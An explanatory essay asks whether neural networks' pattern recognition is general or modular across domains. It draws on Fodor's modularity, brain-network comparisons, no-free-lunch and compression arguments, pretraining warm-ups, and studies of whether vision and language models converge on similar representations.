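# General and modular pattern recognition in neural networks, and what transfers between domains

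## What would make a network's pattern recognition general or modular?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Training adjusts a large collection of numbers in the network, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples well. These networks recognise patterns in very different material. A single chatbot can add up a bill, describe a photograph, find a bug in a program and guess why a character in a story is angry.

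A network that handles arithmetic, images, code and people might do most of its processing with machinery shared across these domains, or training might have produced separate parts for each. (A domain here is a family of tasks grouped by subject or type of input.) The truth could lie anywhere between these two simple accounts, and it could differ from one aspect of the network to another.

Engineers care about the answer because they want to know whether a month of training on mathematics will also improve a model's legal reasoning. Safety researchers worry about whether a model's excellent coding is any reason to expect good judgement from it about medical advice.

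### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Models that accept images cut the picture into small squares and treat each square in much the same way. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activations that encodes the input there.

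Each layer computes something and adds the result to the list it receives instead of replacing it, so each token carries a running total from the bottom of the stack to the top. This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer has access to what earlier layers have added to it.

Most of the work inside a layer falls to two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. In "The film was long and the ending was dull", a head working at "dull" can put a high weighting on "ending" and copy information across from there. Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. In the simplest version, neuron $i$ takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream $x$, passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$ that roughly turns negative values into zero, and adds a multiple of its own output pattern $v_i$ back into the stream:

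$$x \leftarrow x + \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\,v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ determine what the neuron responds to, and $v_i$ determines what it contributes when active. Researchers who count "neurons" in a language model usually mean these units, and a large model has millions of them. A circuit is the subset of heads and neurons that carries out a given task. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

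Training comes in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. After each batch, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the network further to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces its own answers, a human rater or a checking program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any of these stages can alter any weight unless engineers freeze part of the network, so training on one subject can change behaviour in another.

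### What counts as a module

Psychologists debated whether people use shared or separate mental machinery for different subjects long before transformers existed. Much of their vocabulary comes from *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor described two ways to divide a mind into faculties. A horizontal faculty performs one kind of operation on any subject, so a single faculty of judgement would distinguish weight from mass and a tort from a misdemeanour. A vertical faculty handles one subject with its own resources. Fodor traced the idea of vertical faculties to Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the founder of phrenology, who denied that there is a general faculty of memory. In Gall's view, a musician's memory for music belongs to the musical faculty.

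A model that scores 90% in mathematics and 50% in law may be using the same parts for both. Inferring separate parts from the scores alone would repeat Gall's main argument about human memory. He reasoned that if people had one all-purpose memory, anyone good at remembering tunes would be equally good at remembering geometry. Since people aren't like that, he concluded that they must have several memories. Fodor thought this was plainly a fallacy, since the same faculty can be strong in one use and weak in another. Top chess players, for example, remember board positions much better than they remember other things, but the advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in ways that make no sense. Their grasp of the game helps them remember, so there is no need to suppose a special chess memory.

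A module is a vertical faculty of a strict kind. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared it to a special-purpose computer with a private database. It can use only that database and current sensory input, not the rest of what the person knows. This restriction is called informational encapsulation. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, because the knowledge that they match doesn't reach the part of vision that compares them.

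Encapsulation is the most important of Fodor's nine marks of a module. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system is modular if it has most of the nine to an appreciable degree, so modularity comes in degrees. Fodor wrote the list with brains in mind, and some of the marks apply to networks much better than others.

Researchers can test three of the marks fairly directly. The first is domain specificity, meaning that a system deals with a narrow range of inputs. Researchers can run tasks from several domains through the network and see which components matter for each. The second is a characteristic pattern of breakdown. Some brain injuries take away the ability to recognise faces but leave a person otherwise cognitively normal. The equivalent in a network is ablation, which means disabling or replacing components to see which abilities suffer.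 Networks are much better suited to this than brains, because an experimenter can choose exactly which neurons to remove, put them back and try again with others. The third is fixed neural architecture, or dedicated circuitry. Comparing the components used for different tasks gives evidence about this.

Encapsulation is harder to establish because a standard transformer's wiring gives later layers access to everything that earlier layers put into the residual stream. A circuit could still be encapsulated in practice if its weights make it insensitive to most of that information. An experimenter could check by changing a relevant fact elsewhere in the prompt and seeing whether the circuit's activations change. Limited central accessibility is the reverse idea, that the rest of the mind gets a module's output but not its working. Researchers could test it by asking a model about intermediate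 results that they can read from its activations. They can also study the developmental mark, a characteristic pace and order, through snapshots saved during training. But Fodor had an inborn timetable in mind, and a network's weights start out random.

The remaining three tests are not much use. Modules are fast and run whether or not you want them to, but an ordinary transformer runs every layer on every token, so all of its parts pass both tests. The third test is whether outputs are "shallow", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that it is unclear exactly what the term means.

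Fodor applied the notion of modularity only to perception and language. He argued that thinking is not modular, because anything a person knows might bear on what they ought to believe next; a fact about plants could in principle matter to astronomy. Critics of the claim that perception is encapsulated point to cases such as the double flash illusion, where people who are shown one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes. Evolutionary psychologists argued that reasoning is modular too, though they had to loosen the definition to say so. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), dropped the requirements of encapsulation and automatic operation and kept functional specialisation.

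Work on neural networks mostly follows the looser usage. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system modular if its elements form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Typically the groups are specialised, exchange information only when needed, and can do their own jobs without the others. The groups in a transformer are not labelled, so researchers look for them by studying what the components do. For that purpose, a network can be defined as modular to the extent that tasks in one domain depend mostly on parts that other domains do not need. A network could fully meet this definition without containing a module in Fodor's sense. Finding separate neurons for two kinds of reasoning is therefore not yet evidence against Fodor, who denied that reasoning is encapsulated.

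### The brain as a yardstick

To test whether different domains use different parts of a model, researchers must first decide which tasks belong together. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) grouped 46 tasks according to four networks in the human brain and found that language models show a similar division.

The language network responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. The theory of mind network is active when people work out what others believe, want or feel. Regions for intuitive physics respond when people predict how objects will move or whether a stack will stay up. The multiple demand network, which stands in for formal reasoning in this scheme, is active during many difficult tasks. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues,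 2020) mapped this network in 449 people by looking for areas that responded more to a harder memory task than to an easier one, more to harder reasoning about shapes than to easier reasoning, and more to mental arithmetic than to listening to stories. It found ten core areas in each hemisphere.

The brain network labelled a "formal reasoning module" is also the one neuroscientists regard as the brain's best example of a domain-general system. The two descriptions are compatible because a network can serve many demanding tasks and still have no role in understanding a sentence. The word "general" therefore means little unless one specifies what is general and across which tasks.

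The boundaries between the four networks are also less firm than a list suggests. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned people doing logic problems. Working out a rule from examples (what turns [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]?) engaged the multiple demand network, but judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises engaged neither that network nor the language network. Two patients with severe aphasia, who scored at or below chance on understanding sentences, did logic tasks normally, which supports the separation from language. The link between formal reasoning and the multiple demand network is less well supported. The preprint *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* describes a further frontal network, distinct from all four, that responds to deduction, induction and multiplication.

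Intuitive physics has a similar problem. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* reports that people who do well on one physical prediction task tend to do well on others, and that neither spatial ability nor working memory explains this. That seems to point to a specialised system. But when Maione and Liu (2026) scanned 28 adults for *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, the brain regions that responded more to colliding objects than to chasing agents showed an equally large difference in response between a hard and an easy spatial memory task.

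Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been checked against brain recordings, and that some of their assignments are hypotheses. The scheme is probably useful mainly because it fixes the groups from outside, so experimenters cannot choose them to suit the result.

### Five claims

When people say that a network's abilities are general, they may have any of these in mind:

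1. One learning procedure works in every domain. The same design and the same rule for adjusting weights succeed on text, images and sums.
2. Different models reach similar representations. Networks with separate training come to treat the same items as alike.
3. Tasks share circuits. The components that matter for one task also matter for another.
4. Training transfers. Practice in one domain changes performance in another, for better (positive transfer) or worse (negative transfer).
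5. Evaluative standards carry over. An evaluative standard is the criterion by which a system in fact ranks answers, actions or outcomes as better or worse, and the claim is that a standard learned in one domain also governs others.

It is easy to slide from one of these to the next. A small invented network shows why that is a mistake.

The network has two jobs. Given two numbers, it must output their sum. Given a two-word film review, it must say whether the reviewer liked the film. For the reviews it stores a score for each word, say +2 for "pretty" and −1 for "dull", adds the two scores, and answers "liked" if the total is above zero. Both jobs need an adder, a neuron that computes

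$$h = a x_1 + b x_2$$

with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1.

Suppose there is only one such neuron and both tasks use it. Ablating it makes both fail, so the tasks clearly share a circuit. If the network then trains on more reviews and learns a score of −2 for "dreary", it gets better at reviews. Its addition doesn't change, because word scores play no part in adding numbers, so the tasks share a neuron without either helping the other.

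Sharing can also do damage. If a new batch of reviews came from people who put their real opinion last, "pretty, dull" would be a bad review and "dull, pretty" a good one. With equal weights the order makes no difference, so no choice of word scores gets both right, and training has to change the adder. Setting $b$ to 3 fixes the reviews, since "pretty, dull" now comes to 2 − 3 = −1 and "dull, pretty" to −1 + 6 = 5, but the network now gets 15 for 3 + 4. Han and colleagues suggest this sort of interference as one reason separate neurons might develop, because an update that improves one domain tends to disturb another when the neurons behind different computations are mixed together.

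Another network of the same design, with different random starting weights, might end up with two adders, one for numbers and one for word scores. Ablating the number adder ruins the network's arithmetic but doesn't affect how it scores reviews, so by the ablation test the network is perfectly modular. But both neurons perform the same computation, so it would be wrong to conclude that arithmetic and sentiment require different kinds. Transfer is also possible between separate neurons. If an engineer trains the number adder and then copies its weights into the word adder, training on sums gives the network a head start on reviews, even though the two tasks share no neurons.

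Gradient descent could have produced either version, so the success of one learning procedure doesn't show whether a network's circuits are general or modular. Similar representations don't show this either. A network with one adder and a network with two could both place "dreary" close to "dull" and 3 close to 4, and a comparison of which items lie near each other would then find complete agreement between them. Test scores can't distinguish the two versions either. Fodor illustrated this with two machines that run the same arithmetic programs and give the same answers, although one adds in a single physical step, perhaps by measuring voltages, and the other uses a series of smaller operations.

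A network's standards can also change without affecting its ability to add. Suppose a film studio owns the network and rewards it for finding reviews favourable. Training moves the cut-off from zero to −3, so even "dull, dull", with a total of −2, now counts as "liked". The adder is as accurate as before. The same bias could not appear if the studio asked this toy network to add up its ticket sales, because the cut-off lies outside the path that does the sums. We have no such diagram for a large language model, and accurate arithmetic would not settle whether a bias like this carries over to its other tasks.

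## Can one learning procedure serve every domain?

In the early 2000s, programs for detecting pedestrians in photographs had almost nothing in common with programs for sorting documents by topic. Engineers designed visual features by hand for the first job and built statistical models of word use for the second. Transformers now do both, and also transcribe speech and help predict how proteins fold. Engineers change the input and output stages for each task, but the layers in between have much the same design, and gradient descent sets the weights in every case.

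It isn't obvious why one learning procedure should work in every domain. Pixels, words and amino acids look nothing like each other, and a well-known theorem seems to rule out a learner that is good at everything.

### The no free lunch theorem

Suppose a learner has seen the labels (0 or 1) of a hundred items and has to guess the labels of two more. If every possible labelling of the 102 items is equally likely, the missing labels are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, whatever the first hundred were. Every guess therefore averages 50% accuracy. A guess of 11, for example, gets both labels right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases and neither right in the last.

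In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that every learner gets half of the unseen examples right on average across all possible yes-or-no labelling problems. According to a related theorem, every learner has some problem on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, dispute the common use of these theorems to justify designing a special learner for each kind of data. They point out that nearly all the labellings in Wolpert's average are noise, which nobody needs to learn.

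They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints it. Take these two strings:

- 01010101010101010101
- 01101000111010110010

"Print 01 ten times" is a program for the upper string. If the lower string came from coin flips, probably no program for it is shorter than one that contains it in full. At twenty digits, the difference in length between the two programs is small. At a million digits, the program for the repeating string has barely grown ("print 01 500,000 times"), while the program for the coin flips is about a million digits long.

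Most strings, like the coin flips, can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

The same idea applies to labels. Suppose you want to send a friend the labels $Y$ of $n$ items $X$, and the friend already has the items. You could send a trained model $p$, followed by just enough information to correct its predictions. The shortest possible description of the labels can't be longer than this one, so

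$$\frac{1}{n}K(Y \mid X) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{CE}}{\ln 2} + \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c}{n}$$

CE is the model's cross-entropy, an average error that is low when the model gives the right labels high probability, and $c$ is a small constant. The last term accounts for sending the model, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. So a model of fixed size can do noticeably better than chance on a large enough dataset only if the labels are compressible, which rules out random labels. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real image and tabular datasets this way, and most came out far smaller than random labels would. Real problems are therefore very unusual among those in Wolpert's average.

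### Do networks favour simple functions?

Compressible data are not enough. Countless complicated rules fit any set of examples, so a learner also needs some bias towards the simple ones.

Goldblum and colleagues found such a bias before any training. They gave copies of GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had each copy generate ten symbols. Sequences such as 0, 0, 0, … came out far more often than a fair coin would produce them. Trained copies had the same preference more strongly. GPT-3, its larger successor, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the shortest formula for them grew longer. (One of the short formulas is $(2+i) \times i$, which produces 0, 3, 8, 15, …)

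The bias also helps with data that a network wasn't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues converted each row of tables on airline delays and advert clicks into an image with one pixel per column, then trained image-recognition networks on the images. The networks predicted the labels well, even though neighbouring pixels were no more related than distant ones.

This answers the theorem, but two compressible datasets need not have any pattern in common. Short programs can generate both a file of the letter "e" repeated a million times and a file of the first million digits of π, yet a learner that could only spot repetition would predict the first file perfectly and fail on the second. What is simple for a programming language is also not always simple for a transformer, which does a limited amount of computation on each input. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this limit prevents it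 from running many short algorithms that would generalise well. Experiments are needed to find out whether text, images and sound share patterns that a transformer can pick up.

### A text model that compresses pictures

A good predictor can shrink a file. If a model gives probability $p$ to the symbol that comes next, arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A byte has 256 possible values, so a model that gives them all equal probability takes 8 bits per byte, the same as the original file. A model that gives the correct byte a probability of 1/4 needs only 2 bits to store it.

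Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this to test Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) trained on websites, books and code. They gave it a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes, without changing its weights. The images were compressed to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4% according to the abstract, but to 48.0% and 21.0% according to the full table of results. Chinchilla did better on either set of figures than the standard formats designed for images and audio, PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%).

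These rates don't count the size of the model, which is also needed to decompress the file. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so including it makes the compressed gigabyte about 14,000% of its original size. This makes Chinchilla useless as a replacement for PNG unless you have terabytes of pictures to store. But the model's size matters less for the question of transfer. Including it guards against a model that has memorised the test data, and Chinchilla's training data contained no images or audio, except in the unlikely case that someone had posted a few such files online as text.

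Delétang and colleagues also trained small transformers on Wikipedia alone. These compressed Wikipedia well but expanded images and speech to between 131% and 228% of their original size, so training on text doesn't always produce a general predictor. The small models differed from Chinchilla both in size (3.2 million parameters at most) and in the variety of their training text, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two explains the different results.

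Chinchilla's predictions improved as it got further into each piece, which suggests that it was picking up the statistics of the material. This ability is general but modest, since predicting the next grey value falls far short of recognising a dog.

### A frozen language model

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, had earlier tried to reuse a language model's layers directly. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, which had already been trained on text. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer and some small adjustments in between, about 0.09% of the parameters in a typical case. The tasks included evaluating nested list operations (such as the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3) and classifying handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes, and protein folds.

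The frozen model did about as well as transformers that had all their weights trained on the task. It scored 38.4% against 38% on list operations, 98.0% against 99.1% on digits and 12.7% against 9% on proteins. When Lu and colleagues froze randomly initialized layers instead, accuracy fell to 91.7% on digits and 9.3% on proteins. Frozen layers from an image model did better than the text layers on photographs but reached only 7.5% on proteins, worse than the random layers.

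The trouble was the learning rate, the size of the steps that gradient descent takes. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate for nearly every task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, reran four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They found that the original rate lay just below the point where fully trained models break down, so it had made full training look bad. They also found that the code for the list task cut off long inputs and dropped the closing brackets, which made many of the problems impossible to solve. After they fixed this and chose the best rate for each model, the accuracies (in %) were:

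| Transformer layers | List operations | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Trained on text, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random start, all weights trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text start, all weights trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Frozen layers trained on text beat frozen random layers on all four tasks, but the stronger claim that a frozen language model can match full training did not hold up. With all the weights trainable, pretraining on text gave a clear advantage only when the model received the photographs one pixel at a time.

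### Learning from brackets and cellular automata

Text contains so many kinds of pattern that it is hard to tell which ones helped with images. In more recent experiments, researchers briefly train a network on much simpler material, meaningless strings generated by a short program, and then train it on real data as usual.

Brackets are a popular choice for warm-up data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings in which every opening bracket must eventually close, though pairs may cross, as in "([)]". A model with a billion parameters then reached the same loss (prediction error) on English as without the warm-up, using 33% fewer tokens in total. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used exercises such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. After about two million tokens of these, 0.3% of the amount of text that followed,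 a model reached its usual loss with 55% of the usual text. Models needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for mathematics, where the warm-up was somewhat longer.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a richer warm-up, based on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its neighbours. They drew a new random update rule for every training sequence, so the model had to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. With models of up to 3 billion parameters, this warm-up lowered perplexity by about 4% to 6% on most of the web text, mathematics and code they tried. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options to which a model has narrowed down the next token, so lower is better. The warm-up also worked better than one on ten times as many tokens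 of ordinary text. But it had only a small effect on tests of ability. Given 32 attempts per problem at school mathematics, the model solved 37.9% instead of 36.6%.

The structure of the strings seems to matter, not just the extra training. Hu and colleagues found that warming up on random strings, or on too many brackets, left a model worse at English than no warm-up. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within their best training sequences, the benefit on simple test tasks such as addition and sorting disappeared.

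Hu and colleagues' 33% figure came from a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, running every set-up three times with different random seeds. In English, with the smallest models, the warm-up helped in all three runs for seven of eight set-ups. In the other five languages, it helped in all three runs for only 13 of 40 set-ups, hurt in all three for six, and helped or hurt depending on the seed in the remaining 21.

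It is also unclear how long the advantage lasts. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) warmed up a small model on formal logic and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text. That is roughly 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 33 for Lee and colleagues' largest model. By the end, perplexity was only 1% lower with the warm-up than without it (11.07 against 11.18). The logic-trained model scored 87.4% on 17 language tasks, against 77.3% with no warm-up, but this comparison favours the warm-ups, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up model had reached 80%. Even so, a model warmed up on list exercises like Jiang and colleagues' scored 76.8%, slightly below the model with no warm-up. At least for small models, a warm-up probably speeds up learning more than it improves final performance.

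Training on brackets also helps with vision, where a resemblance to grammar is a less likely explanation. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) spent 1% of an image model's training budget on a warm-up with bracket strings. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, rose from 77.49% to 79.21%, a gain they equate with 28% of the image data. But a rival method reached 78.68% without warm-up data, by setting the initial attention weights to imitate a pattern found in trained models. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better initial weights rather than from learning about nesting. *Procedural Core* (2026) extends the warm-up method by training one small network on bracket strings and then expanding its weights to initialise vision models of any size.

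### Learning with no real data at all

In the purest test, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) trained models only on the output of random computations. It found that they predicted a variety of real data better than chance, and that larger models did better.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced the random computations with a search. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Another, the learner, is trained to predict the bytes that the programs print. They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but random bytes are the hardest to predict and a network can learn nothing from them. They settled on rewarding output that would push the learner's weights further in the direction they had already been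 moving.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner, without further training, on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its error fell smoothly as they used more computing power for self-play, and much more slowly when they used a fixed distribution of random programs instead. The real data had one small influence, because the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

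This experiment is the best evidence that very different domains share some learnable structure, because the model can't have learned that structure from human writing. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the shared structure includes copying, recursion and building larger patterns from smaller ones. The experiment also shows a limit, since no amount of practice on abstract programs will teach a model facts such as that Paris is in France.

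### A general learner with specialised parts

A warm-up on meaningless strings helps with both English and code, but through different parts of the network. Jiang and colleagues located the benefit by keeping some of the warmed-up layers and resetting the rest to random values. Keeping the attention layers worked best for pure code, while keeping the feed-forward layers worked best for English. The shared benefit therefore does not show that the two domains share machinery in the finished model.

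One experiment combined attention layers from a network that had practised removing duplicates with feed-forward layers from one that had practised a cellular automaton. After training on four test tasks, the hybrid averaged 89.3%, compared with 80.6% for the best network warmed up on a single task and 57.4% for a network with no warm-up. This suggests that, in tiny two-layer networks like these, useful skills can sit in separate, interchangeable parts.

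The division between layers doesn't seem to be fixed. When Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with their automata, the attention layers mattered most for both web text and code, and keeping the warmed-up feed-forward layers made the model worse at web text. The best warm-up also differed by domain, with code gaining most from fairly regular automata and web text from more chaotic ones. So a universal learner can still be quite specialised, both in which training helps it and in which layers store what it learns.

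A preference for simple functions does not favour good standards either. In the film-review network from the previous section, the studio's biased cut-off of −3 is about as simple as an unbiased cut-off of zero.

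## Do separately trained vision and language models represent the world alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect the convergence to increase as networks get larger and more capable. Using the same learning procedure to train one network on photographs and another on text could still produce unrelated representations. The first might group things by shape and texture, and the second by the topics that people discuss together.

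The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only through shadows on a wall. A photograph of a dog on a lead and the sentence "she walked the dog" are like two shadows of similar events. Dogs and leads appear together in both photographs and text, so a network could learn from either that they are related.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks' representations might converge. Many representations are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but far fewer support thousands of different tasks, so broad training leaves a network with fewer options. Larger networks can also express more functions, which makes them more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks are biased towards simple functions, which narrows the options further, and Huh and colleagues expect this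 bias to be stronger in larger networks.

These reasons are fairly persuasive for two networks that receive the same information. They are weaker for photographs and text, since the best representation of one may not be the best representation of the other. Huh and colleagues therefore add a proof for an idealised world, a sequence of separate events in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Their learner practises telling pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the inner product of two representations (a measure of how far they point in the same direction) becomes

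$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If dogs and leads turn up together eight times as often as they would by coincidence, the first term is log 8. It is log 8 whether the learner sees pictures or reads descriptions, because each picture has exactly one description. Both learners therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

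Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are, both from how often they occur together in small photographs and, separately, from language models. In both cases, the colours were arranged roughly as they are in human perception.

Images and text often carry different information. It is hard to express "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph, and no caption describes everything in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the information two networks share limits how similar they can become.

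### Measuring similarity

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give photographs to the first and the photographs' captions to the second. They then check whether both models arrange the items alike, with the same ones close together and the same ones far apart. They compare arrangements rather than individual numbers because the 17th number in one network's representation, for example, has no relation to the 17th in the other's, and the two representations may differ in length.

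The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an item's closest neighbours on which two models agree. If $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A, and $N_B(i)$ is the same for model B, the item's score is

$$s_i = \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

and the overall score is the average over all items.

In a hypothetical example with $k = 2$, six captioned photographs show a poodle, a beagle, a corgi, a ferry, a yacht and a dinghy. In the language model, each dog's two nearest neighbours are the other two dogs, and each boat's are the other two boats. The vision model gives the same lists except for the corgi, whose nearest neighbours are the beagle and the ferry because it was photographed on a jetty. The corgi's two lists share one of two neighbours, so it scores 1/2. The other five items score 1, and the average is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Random lists would score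 2/5 on average, since each list picks two of the five other items.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. It shifts each model's representations so that their average is zero, builds a table for each model of how similar every pair of items is, and measures how well the two tables match. The score runs from 0 for no match to 1 for tables that are proportional to each other. Rotating an arrangement or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score. The largest contrasts among the items affect the score most, so two models that both separate animals from vehicles can score well even if they arrange the animals differently.

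Huh and colleagues mainly used the neighbour score. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with $k = 10$. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, which means the two lists of ten neighbours shared between one and two items on average. Chance would give about a tenth of an item. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

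### What happens with 15 million pictures

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. The score for DINOv2 (a vision model trained without captions) and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. A score of 0.008 means that the two models' lists of an item's ten nearest neighbours have, on average, about 0.08 neighbours in common.

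A larger collection makes the test harder because it offers closer neighbours. Suppose the collection grows to nine dogs and nine boats. The dogs are three poodles, three beagles and three corgis, and each breed has one dog sitting, one standing and one running. The vision model arranges them mainly by pose, so the sitting poodle's two nearest neighbours are the sitting beagle and the sitting corgi. The language model arranges them mainly by breed, so the sitting poodle's two nearest neighbours are the other poodles. The two models share no neighbours for any dog, and if the same is true of the boats, the score is zero, although both models still separate dogs from boats perfectly. The difference would not have shown up in a small collection with one dog of each breed.

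Raising $k$ to 8 in this example brings the score back to 1, because each dog's list then contains all the other dogs. Koepke and colleagues saw a similar effect in real data. When they set $k$ to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same from a thousand items to 15 million. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so their experiment tested for broad groupings.

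Two identical representations have the same neighbours in a collection of any size, so they would score 1 even with this many candidates. Similar representations also score well. When Koepke and colleagues compared a smaller OpenLLaMA with a larger one, and DINOv2 with another image encoder, the pairs kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, so it indicates real but weak agreement.

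A more serious objection is that Wikipedia captions are short. If a caption doesn't mention that the dog is sitting, no language model could group it with other sitting dogs. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs and machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. With the longer captions, vision and language models reached 83–92% of the similarity that vision models have with each other, as measured by CKA, which mostly reflects broad contrasts. They reached only 51–58% on a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures.

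Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. This summary is probably right, though one of their own results fits it less neatly. When they ranked distances only among pictures of the same class, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) also reports some agreement on details. When people chose the better of two images for the same prompt, the preferred image's representation matched the language model's representation of the prompt more closely.

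He and colleagues also tested what the shared part depends on. Turning photographs grey or tilting them by 15 degrees reduced the match only slightly, but deleting the foreground objects reduced it a lot. Scrambling the words of the captions made it harder to predict the language model's representations from the vision model's. So the match seems to depend mostly on what is in the picture and what the sentence means. Averaging a language model's representations of several captions for one image also improved the match, perhaps because averaging keeps the content and removes differences in wording.

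### Are better language models more like vision models?

Huh and colleagues predicted a trend, so low similarity today might not matter if it were still rising. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pictures. Among recent models, similarity to DINOv2 levelled off as scores rose on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The upward trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. In a collection of a million pictures, with $k$ still at 10, the trend disappeared even for the older models.

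Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions caused the flattening. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on photographs that people had described in careful detail. Similarity rose with the language models' general knowledge (a correlation of 0.66), even after a language model had cut the captions to a tenth of their length (0.59). The correlation was weaker with the Wikipedia captions (0.46). The length of the captions therefore probably matters less than whether they are clean and describe the picture.

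But Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between a language model's similarity to vision models and its scores on school mathematics. Huh and colleagues had reported that models closer to DINOv2 did better on the same mathematics test, so this part of the original trend hasn't held up. Skill at arithmetic doesn't seem to make a language model more like a vision model, even if a better grasp of the world does. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024, so their result restores the trend only for broad groupings.

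Comparing different pairs of models helps show what counts as a high similarity score. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. This was higher than the score for CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match images with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 between models of the same modality.

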